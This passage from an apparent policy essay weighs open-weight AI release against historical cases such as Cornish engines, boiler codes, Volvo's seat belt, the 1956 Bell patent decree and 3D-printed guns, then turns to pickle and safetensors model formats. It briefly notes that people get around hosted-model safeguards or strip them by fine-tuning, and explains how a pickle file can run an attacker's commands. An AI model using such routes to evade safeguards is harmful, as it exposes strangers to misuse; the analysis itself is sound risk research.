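Once Watt's patent expired, Cornish engineers could legally copy his engine, but the improvement came only when they also had a common measure and a reason to share their results. Nuvolari traces that reason to how the mines were financed. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when engineers at one mine learned from those at another, and an engineer with a high published duty could expect more work. We can't compare Cornwall with a similar mining district that lacked Lean's reports, and some of the improvement would probably have come anyway from higher steam pressures and better workmanship.

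Lean's reports recorded coal and water but not boiler explosions, and safety improved separately and much more slowly. In 1803 one of Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich and killed several people. He responded by adding a second safety valve and a lead plug that would melt if the water ran low. Much of the remedy therefore existed almost from the beginning, but other builders and operators were free to leave it out, and many of them did so.

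In the United States the worst explosions were on steamboats. John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) follows the long argument over whether the government had the right to regulate boilers. Congress passed a weak law in 1838. In 1852, after many more deaths, it passed a stronger one that required boiler tests, limited pressure and made engineers on passenger steamers hold licences. Even so, the steamboat *Sultana* blew up in 1865 and killed more than a thousand people. The next year, a Hartford company began selling boiler insurance and sent its own inspectors to the boilers it covered, because it would have to pay if they burst.

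Factories on land still had a mix of local boiler rules, or none. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted a boiler code in 1907, and other states began to write their own. Manufacturers might then have had to build a different boiler for each state, which gave them a commercial reason to want one set of rules. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code that states and cities later wrote into law.

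Engineers more than doubled the efficiency of Cornish engines in under thirty years of open reporting, while American boiler makers didn't reach a common safety code until more than a century after the first high-pressure engines. Mine owners paid for wasted coal, but the people killed in boiler explosions were mostly passengers and workers, who had no say in the boiler's design.

### A free seat belt and the laws that made people wear it

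Volvo's three-point seat belt seems like the best case for openness, because the technology the company shared was itself a safety measure. Nils Bohlin, a Volvo engineer who had worked on ejector seats, designed a single strap that crosses the lap and chest and fastens at one point beside the hip. Volvo began fitting the belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the patent for free. Almost every car in the world now has Bohlin's belt.

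Volvo's combined lap and shoulder belt needed regulation as well as free access to become standard in American cars. Federal rules made American carmakers fit shoulder belts in the front of new cars from 1968, but for several years most of them used separate lap and shoulder belts, which were clumsier than Volvo's free design. The combined belt became standard in American front seats only with the 1974 models, when the rules required it, fifteen years after Volvo had offered it to everyone.

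In the early 1980s, nearly every car on American roads had seat belts, but government observers counted only about 14% of drivers wearing one. In 1984, New York passed the first state law requiring adults to wear them. Many other states followed, and by 1987 about 42% of drivers wore belts. Britain offers a cleaner comparison because its law took effect for the whole country on one day, January 31, 1983. Belt use among drivers rose from about 40% to more than 90% within months. Neither the belts nor their price changed during that time, so the law is by far the most likely cause.

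Mandates can also fail. For the 1974 models, American regulators accepted a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and by the end of 1974 Congress had banned regulators from requiring it.

It seems plausible that Volvo's free seat belt patent made the later laws easier to pass, since no government had to force carmakers to pay a competitor, but nobody can observe what would have happened if Volvo had charged a fee. An AI developer who publishes a good safety method is in much the same position as Volvo in 1959. Rivals can copy the method for free, but users can still choose not to use it, as drivers could with seat belts.

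### What happened when Bell's patents became free

None of these histories can separate the effect of free access from the effects of other changes at the time. A 1956 court settlement comes much closer to isolating it.

The Bell System ran most of the American telephone network. It also owned Western Electric, which made the equipment, and Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor. In 1949 the US government sued to break up Bell. The Department of Defense opposed the breakup, and the case ended on January 24, 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Bell had to license all its existing patents without royalties. It had previously charged royalties of 1% to 6% of a product's net sales price. The decree covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. It also barred Bell from every business except telecommunications.

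Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used the decree as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that changes conditions for some cases and not for others. To find out whether other companies built more inventions on Bell's patents once these were free, they counted citations, since a new patent has to cite the older patents it builds on. The measure is noisy because patent examiners add some citations themselves.

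The study used Bell patents that predated the lawsuit, so that Bell could not have changed what it patented in response. It matched each one to patents from other owners with the same publication year, technical class and number of citations up to 1949. This gave 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 comparison patents. The two groups attracted citations at almost the same rate from 1949 to 1954, which suggests that they would have continued to do so without the decree.

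The main estimate comes from this equation:

citations = α + β₁ × Bell + β₂ × Later + β₃ × (Bell × Later) + error

Bell is 1 for a Bell patent and 0 for any other. Later is 1 for the years 1955 to 1960 and 0 for 1949 to 1954. The treatment period starts in 1955 because Bell had proposed compulsory licensing in mid-1954, so companies could anticipate it. β₁ captures any constant difference between the groups, and β₂ captures the fall in citations as all patents age. β₃ is the extra change in citations to Bell patents.

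The increase came to 0.020 citations per patent per year. Without the decree, the estimates imply that a Bell patent would have received 0.183 − 0.004 − 0.064 = 0.115 citations a year from other companies, so the increase is 0.020 / 0.115, or about 17%. In absolute terms the effect is modest, at one extra citation a year for every fifty patents. Over six years and all 7,820 patents, it adds up to about 940 citations. Watzinger and colleagues value the inventions behind these citations at up to $5.7 billion, but this assumes that none of those inventions would have existed without the decree. *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version, puts the upper limit at $5.8 billion.

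Citations to Bell's patents might have risen in 1955 for some reason other than the decree. The decree provides a good check because it excluded General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already had an agreement to share patents with Bell. A fourth company, ITT, had a similar arrangement. If Bell's technology had become more popular for another reason, these four companies should also have cited it more. They accounted for 12% of all citations to Bell's patents, enough for a change to be detectable, but the researchers found no change.

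Citations rose by 32% among small newcomers, meaning inventors and companies that held fewer than ten patents and had filed their first less than ten years earlier. Among everyone else they rose by about 6%, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Unlike large companies, start-ups had few patents of their own to offer Bell in exchange for a licence.

In telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was about, there was almost no increase. Bell's telephone companies still bought equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones from anyone else. A witness told Congress that it was rather useless to let people make a product they could not sell. Free technology helped newcomers only where the former owner did not control the customers. Brookings' *Happy anniversary, Alexander Graham Bell. What have we learned in 150 years?* (2026) counts the decree among the policies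 that made room for competition on the early internet, and urges governments to keep AI open in a similar way. The essay doesn't mention the telecommunications result, which fits poorly with its argument.

Bell seems to have kept inventing after the decree forced it to give its patents away. Its citations of its own patents fell slightly, by less than other companies' citations of them rose, and its research spending held up. But Bell was a regulated monopoly that could earn a set return on its investment, and it could charge for patents published after the decree. An AI company that gives away a model it paid to train has no such protection.

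Watzinger and colleagues also claim a longer-lasting effect. Patent applications rose by about 25% more in narrow technical fields where Bell held a freed patent than in neighbouring fields where it held none. This claim is less convincing, because the gap began to widen in 1953, before Bell had proposed anything. Bell had started licensing the transistor in 1952, which may explain some of the widening.

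In *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, three of the same researchers, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, found that use of the transistor spread dramatically after 1952, when Bell began to license it and held symposia to teach other companies how it worked. Both the licences and the teaching mattered. A later cut in royalties brought no further increase, so for a technology this difficult, lower royalties seem to have mattered less than permission and instruction.

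The main Bell study is the strongest causal evidence in any of these cases that free access speeds up later invention. The effect could well be larger for AI, because outsiders can't inspect or alter a closed model's weights at all, whereas anyone could read Bell's patents before 1956 and lacked only the right to use them. But the study measures later invention by counting citations, whatever the new invention's purpose, so a new way to remove a model's safeguards would count too.

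### Cheap printers and home-made guns

3D printing comes closer to AI in this respect, because the same machine can make a replacement part or a weapon. The main patent on building objects from layers of melted plastic, held by the company Stratasys, expired in October 2009. Adrian Bowyer at the University of Bath had already started RepRap, a project that published designs for a printer anyone could build. Once the patent expired, companies could sell machines based on such designs without a licence. Desktop printers soon sold for one or two thousand dollars, whereas earlier commercial machines had cost ten thousand or more.

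In May 2013 an American group called Defense Distributed published the files for a mostly plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The group took the files down when the State Department told it to, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites and are still easy to find.

The harm that followed is hard to measure. In 2017, police asked the US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives to trace 1,629 suspected home-made guns they had recovered. In 2021, they asked it to trace 19,273. These figures, which people often cite as evidence about 3D printing, combine printed guns with guns assembled from commercial kits, and kits probably account for most of the total. Police also became better at recognising and reporting home-made guns. The figures show that these guns became a real problem in the United States, but not how much of the problem came from open designs.

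The danger added by publishing a printable gun design also depends on what weapons people could already get. In much of the United States, an adult can buy a better gun in a shop, so a printed one matters mainly to someone who can't pass a background check or doesn't want a record of the purchase. The same design adds more danger in countries with strict gun laws. Insurgents in Myanmar have fought with printed guns, and in 2019 a man who attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, carried home-made weapons with some printed parts.

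In the decade after 2013, 3D printer makers did not adopt a common safeguard. Some websites banned gun files and others welcomed them. Several American states passed laws against printing guns or sharing the files, while British law already treated a printed gun like any other. A printer company gains little by blocking certain shapes, since customers can switch to another brand or build a machine from published plans. Over the same years, the printers improved quickly and came to share file formats and much of their software.

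In the table, "safety practice" includes reliability for the railway barcode, where an error misplaced a freight car and hurt nobody directly.

| Case | What people opened | Did use spread? | Did safety practice converge? | What made it converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway barcode, 1967 | A common standard, though Sylvania owned the system | Labels yes, scanners hardly at all | No; label upkeep varied by company | Nothing; the railways dropped it |
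| Cornish pumping engines, from 1811 | Engine designs and monthly performance figures | Yes | Not through the reports, which covered efficiency | Not applicable |
| High-pressure boilers, from about 1800 | A design idea that no single patent controlled | Yes | Yes, after more than a century | Disasters, insurers, laws and makers who wanted one code |
| Three-point seat belt, 1959 | Volvo's patent | Yes, over about fifteen years | Yes, in both fitting and wearing | Mostly legal requirements |
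| Bell System patents, 1956 | 7,820 patents, free of royalties | Yes, but hardly in telecommunications | Watzinger and colleagues did not study it | Not applicable |
| Desktop 3D printing, from 2009 | An expired patent and published designs | Yes | No, in the first decade of printed guns | Nothing; laws differed by place |

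## Theory: when open access produces shared standards and when it spreads harm

Coal-saving engine designs spread much faster than safe boilers did. The economics of standards helps explain why by distinguishing practices that profit the firm adopting them from those that mostly protect other people.

### Why firms match each other's formats

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, studied competition between products with network effects, which become more valuable to each user as more people use them. The effect can be direct, as when new telephone owners give existing owners more people to call, or indirect, as when a popular computer attracts more software. Barcodes and scanners have indirect network effects.

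Suppose two firms must each choose format A or format B. The first number in each cell is firm 1's gain and the second is firm 2's.

| | Firm 2 chooses A | Firm 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 chooses A | 5, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Firm 1 chooses B | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |

Once both firms use A, a firm that switches to B on its own sees its payoff drop from 5 to 2. Neither wants to switch, so the agreement lasts without inspectors or fines. The same holds if both start with B.

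Real firms often disagree about which format is better. If firm 1 gets 6 when both use format A but only 4 when both use B, and firm 2 the reverse, both still prefer any match to a mismatch, but each has a reason to hold out for its favorite. The grocery trade was in roughly this position in the 1960s, when manufacturers wanted a longer product number than retailers did. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) describes two ways to settle such a disagreement. Firms can negotiate before any of them makes a choice it can't reverse, as the grocery trade did, or one firm can commit itself and the others can follow. An AI developer who publishes a model in a particular file format is committing first.

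Some firms also profit from being incompatible. In Katz and Shapiro's model, the price a firm can charge is

price = A + v(y) − z

where A is the most that any buyer would pay for the product without a network, y is the number of users buyers expect the firm's network to have, v(y) is what a network of that size adds for each buyer, and z is the total sales of all firms. If production costs nothing, each firm does best by selling a quantity equal to its price, so its profit is the price squared.

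For example, suppose A = 6, v(6) = 6 and v(9) = 7.5. Two firms sell incompatible products, and buyers expect firm 1 to end up with 6 users and firm 2 with none. Firm 1 can charge 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, so it sells 6 units. Firm 2 could charge only 6 + 0 − 6 = 0, so it sells nothing, as buyers expected. If they had expected firm 2 to win instead, they would also have been right. If the products are compatible, the firms share one network of 9 users, and each sells 4.5 units at a price of 6 + 7.5 − 9 = 4.5.

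| | Incompatible | Compatible |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's profit | 36 | 20.25 |
| Firm 2's profit | 0 | 20.25 |
| Buyers' gain (z²/2) | 18 | 40.5 |
| Total | 54 | 81 |

The dominant firm loses almost 16 from compatibility, and the other firm gains about 20. Together the firms gain only 4.5, while the total gain including buyers is 27. If it cost 10 to make the products compatible, the firms as a group would refuse, even though society would still be 17 better off. Katz and Shapiro likewise find, more generally, that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to resist compatibility, weaker firms tend to want it, and the industry's joint incentive is too small. In a later survey, Farrell and Klemperer also judge that firms probably choose incompatibility too often. Some economists think this worry is overstated, because the owner of a network can often use prices and contracts to get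 people to join. IBM, for instance, gave its barcode symbol away partly to sell scanners.

Farrell and Saloner (1986) point out in *Installed Base and Compatibility* that an industry with existing users can keep an old standard for too long, because the first people to switch bear most of the disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else. Department stores took ten years to leave OCR-A for the UPC. An industry can also switch too readily, because the people who switch ignore the harm to those who still use the old standard.

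A common format may arrive late or be the wrong one, but firms that share it have a reason to keep it. Roberts and Ziosi note in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* that AI companies have little need for their systems to work together, except for open-source models. This theory should therefore fit open-weight AI best.

### A safeguard that nobody wants to pay for

Now suppose a safeguard costs each developer who adopts it 4 and brings that developer a benefit of 1, perhaps in reputation. It also brings outsiders a benefit of 6, because they are less likely to become victims of misuse.

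| | Developer 2 adopts | Developer 2 does not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 adopts | −3, −3 (outsiders gain 12) | −3, 0 (outsiders gain 6) |
| Developer 1 does not | 0, −3 (outsiders gain 6) | 0, 0 (outsiders gain 0) |

A developer loses 3 by adopting the safeguard, whatever the other developer does. Society gains 3 each time a developer adopts it, but the developers are better off if neither does. A committee of ten chief executives could not fix this by talking, because their companies would gain nothing from the agreement. Somebody has to change the payoffs by fining developers more than 3 for leaving out the safeguard, paying them more than 3 to adopt it, or refusing to buy a model without it.

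Roberts and Ziosi distinguish between the same types of standard. Companies need little encouragement to adopt standards that let products work together, but they usually need pressure from regulators, customers or public opinion to adopt standards that limit harm to others. The 50 experts on AI standards they interviewed said that few companies had adopted the international ones, and blamed weak incentives. Roberts and Ziosi also doubt that big customers can force AI companies to adopt standards as Walmart did with its suppliers, because so many industries buy the same AI models that no single buyer has much power.

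Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, are more hopeful about voluntary standards. They argue that private bodies have more technical knowledge than governments, can revise their rules faster and can work across borders. They concede that such standards aren't binding and that industry can capture the process, but say it is unfair to compare them with a perfect regulator that doesn't exist. This is a good argument about who should write a standard, but it gives a developer who would lose 3 no reason to follow one. Mueller and Yoo themselves want government support for the system.

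### Protecting the user and protecting strangers

The developer's return is small in this example because the safeguard protects strangers. Many safety practices protect the user instead, and the market can reward those. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. Bad legal advice from the chatbot about cancelling a booking hurts the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay for a safer model.

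In Tsoy's model, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms. A firm's cost per unit of output is

c = a + b / N^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how expensive the model's errors are, N is the effective number of safety-training examples and β measures how quickly training helps. If β is 0.5, going from 100 examples to 400 halves the cost of errors, from b/10 to b/20. A firm with lower costs also takes sales from its rivals. Competing firms therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of their industry as a whole.

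The provider may spend too little on safety training, because the training helps every firm using the model but the provider receives only the share of the gain it can negotiate in fees. If extra training costs 4 and raises the firms' profits by 6, a provider that can negotiate half of the gain receives 3 and is better off skipping it. Developers who give their weights away probably have even less incentive to spend on safety training, unless they earn money from hosting or from their reputation. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that accidents cost the firms using the model, so the result applies to protecting users, not third parties.

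A model's refusal to write malware protects strangers. The person asking for malware would prefer a model without that safeguard, and most other customers never notice it. Some practices protect both users and strangers, such as training a model to ignore instructions hidden on a web page that could make it leak a company's customer records. But users may not adopt a practice even when it protects them. Most American drivers didn't wear the seat belts already in their cars until the law required it.

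### When 99% is almost everything and when it is almost nothing

If 99% of products carry a barcode, a shop gets nearly all the benefit of its scanners. A cashier scans 99 items out of 100 and keys in the other one. If scanning saves two seconds an item, the shop saves 198 of a possible 200 seconds.

Now suppose there are 1,000 equally capable open models and 99% of them keep a safeguard against helping with cyberattacks. An attacker needs only one model without the safeguard and still has 10 to choose from. Even if each model had a 99.9% chance of keeping the safeguard, independently of the others, the chance that all 1,000 kept it would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99% each, it would be about 1 in 23,000. Nearly all of the benefit comes when the last few models adopt the safeguard, and those models are likely to belong to the developers least interested in safety.

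The example assumes that the models are equally capable, which they rarely are. If the ten unguarded models are two years behind the rest, the attacker gets only the abilities of two years ago. The number of unguarded models then matters less than how capable the best one is. Hardware costs also limit attackers, since someone who can't afford the machines to run a large model has to rent them from a hosting company, which can refuse to run the dangerous versions.

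Attackers also have to know which model to use. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, ask whether it matters if a developer weakens its safeguards when a rival's equally capable model already lacks them. Weakening them would leave misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues find the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. A criminal may simply use the most famous model, so the 990 safeguards in the example would stop some people, though probably not the most determined.

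Defences outside the model can matter more than any of this. Tse and colleagues mention rules that would make DNA suppliers check the sequences customers order. If every supplier did so, an unguarded model that could design a pathogen would be less useful to someone who couldn't get the material to make it. But these checks, too, could fail even if 99% of suppliers ran them, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier.

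Partial adoption works much better against accidents. Williams and colleagues note that harm from bad health advice is likely to grow with the number of people exposed to it. If users are spread evenly over the 1,000 models and 99% of the models have a working safeguard, about 99% of the harm disappears, much as with barcodes.

Each new adopter of a barcode makes it more worthwhile for others to join, but a developer may have less reason to protect strangers from misuse when other developers don't. Williams and colleagues quote Google DeepMind's safety framework, which describes "certain mitigations whose social value is significantly reduced if not broadly applied". Each developer who refuses to adopt a safeguard against misuse gives the rest an excuse to stop using it.

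### When publishing helps the defender

Supporters of open models often borrow an argument from computer security. If researchers publish a flaw in a program, attackers learn about it, but so does the company that can fix it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines how well this argument applies to AI. The paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model. In 2019, OpenAI at first withheld the model's full weights for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied that attackers could easily build their own copy and that defenders needed to study the model. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica to show that copying it was easy.

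Shevlane and Dafoe first consider how much publication helps attackers. It helps them less if they would have found the knowledge anyway or got it from each other, or if they can't understand it or lack the other things they need to use it. Publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but couldn't discover it themselves. Model weights widen this zone, because someone who can't afford to train a model may well be able to run one.

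They then ask similar questions about defenders. Would the defenders have known anyway? How many people will work on a solution once they hear of the problem? Is there a solution, and what would it take to get it to everyone who needs it? Software does well on the last two points, because a programmer can often write a complete fix within weeks and automatic updates can install it on millions of machines.

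In other fields, open publication helps defenders less. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and one of its locks. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system in each building. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect themselves against nuclear weapons.

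Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often closer to locks than to software, because AI misuse often exploits ordinary human habits. In one of their examples, criminals faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Software might detect fake voices, but someone would have to monitor the calls, and attackers can use a published detector to find fakes that pass it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They don't weigh this against the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion isn't an argument for secrecy in general.

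Their framework also separates flaws that an AI model finds in other software from flaws in the model's own safeguards. Suppose an open model finds a flaw in a web browser. Once the browser's maker fixes it and users install the update, the model is useless for that attack, even though everyone still has a copy. The attacker can't avoid the fix by refusing to update, because the fix is on the target's computer. The lesson from software security therefore applies well here, provided that defenders search at least as hard as attackers and that users update promptly, which a hospital with old equipment may not be able to do. A flaw in the model's own safeguards is different, because the attacker can keep the old copy of the model.

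### What a release adds to existing risk

Attackers had tools before open models existed, so the danger of a release depends on what it adds to those tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for judging this marginal risk and applies them to two threats.

| Step | Searching software for security flaws | Making sexual images of people without their consent |
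|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search | Individuals and online groups alter photographs of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; one earlier bot made over 100,000 images |
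| 3. Assess existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, and the same search tools | Platforms can remove images, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | They knew of no successful use by attackers | Non-experts can make images of specific people far more easily, and there are real victims |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Fairly easily, since defenders can use AI too | With difficulty, since people can share images anonymously or in encrypted chats |
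| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Models already released will stay in use |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open weights to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for sexual images. The facts about open weights, such as that nobody can recall them, are the same in both cases. The risks differ because the defences differ and because the new tool improves on the old ones by different amounts. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, they found six of the studies incomplete. Researchers had been disagreeing partly because they were answering different questions.

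The conclusion about software flaws applies to the models of early 2024 and should not be extended to those of 2026. Tse and colleagues report that by 2026 Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, citing dual-use risks. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't assess a threat that nobody has thought of.

### Small steps that add up

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) raises a "boiling frog" problem, in which small increases can add up to a risk that nobody would have accepted at the start. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the total risk by no more than 5%. Fifteen releases that each raise it by 5% would all pass, but together they would double the risk (1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08). If the regulator instead set a fixed ceiling of 50% above the original level, the ninth release would fail (1.05⁹ ≈ 1.55).

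So the choice of baseline can decide the result. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world that lacks modern AI from comparisons with the riskiest models already available, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which they mean. Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to competitors' models. OpenAI said it could relax a safeguard if a rival released an equally dangerous system without one. It promised to announce the change, to stay more protective than the rival and to act only if the overall risk would not rise meaningfully. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can judge a rival's model well enough to know whether the risk would rise. They also warn that the least careful developer could set the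 level of safety for everyone.

OpenAI compared its open-weight model gpt-oss with existing models and judged it not substantially more dangerous. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* points out that the models used for such comparisons keep changing. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had released models of similar ability without publishing comparable evaluations.

Defenders of the marginal-risk approach have several replies. Risks don't always accumulate from one release to the next, because a tenth model that is no better than the other nine may give attackers almost nothing new. They accumulate when each release is more capable than the last, or easier to get and use. The *International AI Safety Report* also notes that better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Tse and colleagues account for this in their thresholds, so a society with strong defences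 could safely accept a model that would be too dangerous for one without them. And if a dangerous model is already public, blocking a similar one may sacrifice its benefits for little extra safety.

These replies justify asking what a release adds, but not comparing it only with last month's models. A developer can report what the release adds beyond the latest rival model and beyond the models available at a fixed date. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers who think someone else will soon publish the same thing should ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

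### The case for openness

Closed models, the baseline for judging open release, can also be misused. Kapoor and colleagues point out that people can get around the safeguards on a hosted model, and that some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, which can remove safeguards too. A company that monitors how customers use its model still has to distinguish attackers from legitimate users, and a request to find flaws in a program looks much the same from an attacker as from the program's maintainer. If a closed model would have given the attacker the same help, publishing the weights adds little risk.

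Openness also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Some research on how a model works inside requires the weights, and a hosted model's filters can block the behaviour a researcher wants to study. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a downloaded model for as long as they like, but not on a closed model that the company has retired.

Defenders may gain more than attackers from cheap access. A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own machines to search its systems for flaws without sending confidential data to another company. It already has its own code and records, which an outside attacker has to steal. Tse and colleagues add that defenders who run their own models depend less on a few providers and can respond faster. They say that whether this lowers the total risk depends on whether defenders adapt faster than attackers gain access to better models.

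If a few companies own every advanced model, they have the power to decide what those models will and won't do for everyone else. A flaw in one model also affects everyone who relies on it, much as the Meltdown and Spectre attacks worked on processors in a large share of the world's computers. Open models let people make different choices, though a popular open model can spread its flaws widely too. The effect of open models on market power is less certain. The *International AI Safety Report* calls it a key evidence gap, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models will do much to reduce concentration in the chip market.

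The best argument for the barcode hypothesis may be that openness makes safeguards cheaper to copy. In the earlier example, a developer refused a safeguard that cost 4 and returned 1. If another developer publishes a finished tool that does the same job, the cost might fall to 0.5, making adoption profitable without any law. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen team has published Qwen3Guard, a separate safety model that others can use. It also calls the science of managing these risks a collective good. Publishing such tools could lead many developers to adopt a common practice, but it would do less about the few who refuse or about users who switch the tool off.

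People who accept all of this can still disagree about whether open release must be proven safe or proven harmful. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. This rule works well when harm appears gradually and people can correct mistakes, but badly if the first clear evidence is a disaster caused by weights that nobody can recall. Requiring proof of safety, however, would make defenders wait for tools they could have used. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* favours a mix of open and closed models and says it is still unclear how much more risk the open ones pose.

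### What the theory predicts

The theory would be wrong, or at least incomplete, if the facts in the right-hand column turned up.

| Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Open-weight developers come to share file formats and software without being forced to | Formats stay split for years although converting between them is cheap |
| Practices that protect users spread faster than practices that protect strangers | Developers adopt both at about the same rate |
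| Costly safeguards for strangers are common only where a law, a large customer or the threat of liability rewards them | Most developers near the frontier adopt them without such pressure |
| Cheap, ready-made safety tools spread more widely than costly testing | Developers ignore free tools, or test thoroughly at their own expense |
| Serious misuse depends on the best model without working safeguards, more than on the share of models that have them | Misuse falls in step with the share of guarded models, even while an equally good unguarded one is available |
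| Open models help defenders most where someone can quickly repair the target, as with software | Defenders do as well against voice fraud or sexual images as against software flaws |

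## Observed technical standards among open-weight models

As the theory predicts, open-weight developers have mostly adopted shared formats voluntarily. They and their users now have common ways to store weights, license them and connect models to other software, and some of these conventions took hold within a year or two. Records of what went into a model have lagged far behind.

### A file that could take over a computer

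To share a model, a developer saves its weights in a file that other people's software can open. For years the usual format was pickle, which comes with the Python programming language. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of open models used it in 2023.

A pickle file is in effect a small program, a list of instructions that Python carries out to rebuild a saved object. One instruction fetches a function by name and another runs it. Normally these functions reassemble the weights, but an attacker can add instructions that fetch the function for running system commands and run it with any command they like. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which opening the model deletes every file on the user's machine. The danger was public knowledge by 2011. According to *PickleBall* (Kellas,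 Li and colleagues, 2025), researchers have since found models on Hugging Face that steal passwords or give an attacker remote control of the computer.

Hugging Face released a replacement called safetensors in September 2022. The file begins with a number giving the length of its header. The header lists the name and data type of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is the weights themselves. The file has no instructions to run, so loading it can't start an attacker's program. The format is less flexible because the file can't describe the model's architecture, which the loading software has to get from somewhere else.

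Hugging Face, the research group EleutherAI and Stability AI then paid for an outside audit of the safetensors library. The security firm Trail of Bits spent two weeks on it (Trail of Bits, *SafeTensors*, 2023) and delivered its report in May 2023 (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*, 2023). The auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run an attacker's code, but they did find imprecise wording in the specification and a missing check that allowed one file to pass as two different formats. The maintainers fixed both (EleutherAI, *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*). Hugging Face then planned to make safetensors the default in transformers, its widely used library for running and training models.

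### Old files that nobody deleted

Casey and colleagues studied 1,032 Hugging Face repositories, the online folders that hold a model's files. All of them predated safetensors and were still active in 2024. About 400 had added a safetensors file by August of that year, nearly always by accepting one that Hugging Face's conversion tool had made. Of these, 394 also kept the old file.

Across the whole site, owners had left 83.5% of the tool's conversion requests unanswered. Anyone can request a conversion of anyone else's public model, and many owners had probably stopped checking, so the figure doesn't necessarily show indifference. The tool also had to open the unsafe file to convert it, and in February 2024 researchers at the security company HiddenLayer showed how an attacker could use this to hijack the service.

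Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained a pickle file in March 2025. People downloaded those repositories 2.1 billion times a month, up from about 500 million two years earlier. But about 1.7 billion of those downloads came from repositories that also offered a safetensors version, which the transformers library loads by default when available. Download counts don't record which file people opened, or whether they opened any.

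Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in only 9.3%. We can't subtract this from 44.9% to get a rate of decline, because the earlier figure covers both old and new repositories. But the low share in new repositories suggests that most developers had stopped using pickle files for new releases within four years, while old files stayed in circulation.

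Safetensors spread only partly because it protected the people who adopted it, since whoever uploads a file chooses the format and whoever downloads it takes the risk. EleutherAI also found that loading was around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor, and one developer quoted by Casey and colleagues said the point was speed more than precaution. Once a library saves in safetensors by default, many people adopt it without making a choice.

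A rival safeguard helps to separate these motives. PyTorch, the main software for building models, has a restricted loader that opens pickle files but blocks any function not on an approved list. It also protects users, but it lacks the speed gain of safetensors and is less convenient. Kellas and colleagues found that 219 of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories contained a model that it could not load. Some library maintainers switched it off so that their users' models would keep working. Protection alone was evidently not enough for them, whereas safetensors was both safer and more convenient.

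In August 2023, the llama.cpp project introduced GGUF, a companion format to Safetensors, for running compressed models quickly, often on personal computers. Like Safetensors, it holds data and no instructions, and people can convert models between the two formats. Open-weight AI therefore has two main modern formats, which is less tidy than a single barcode but causes little trouble.

### Plugs and sockets

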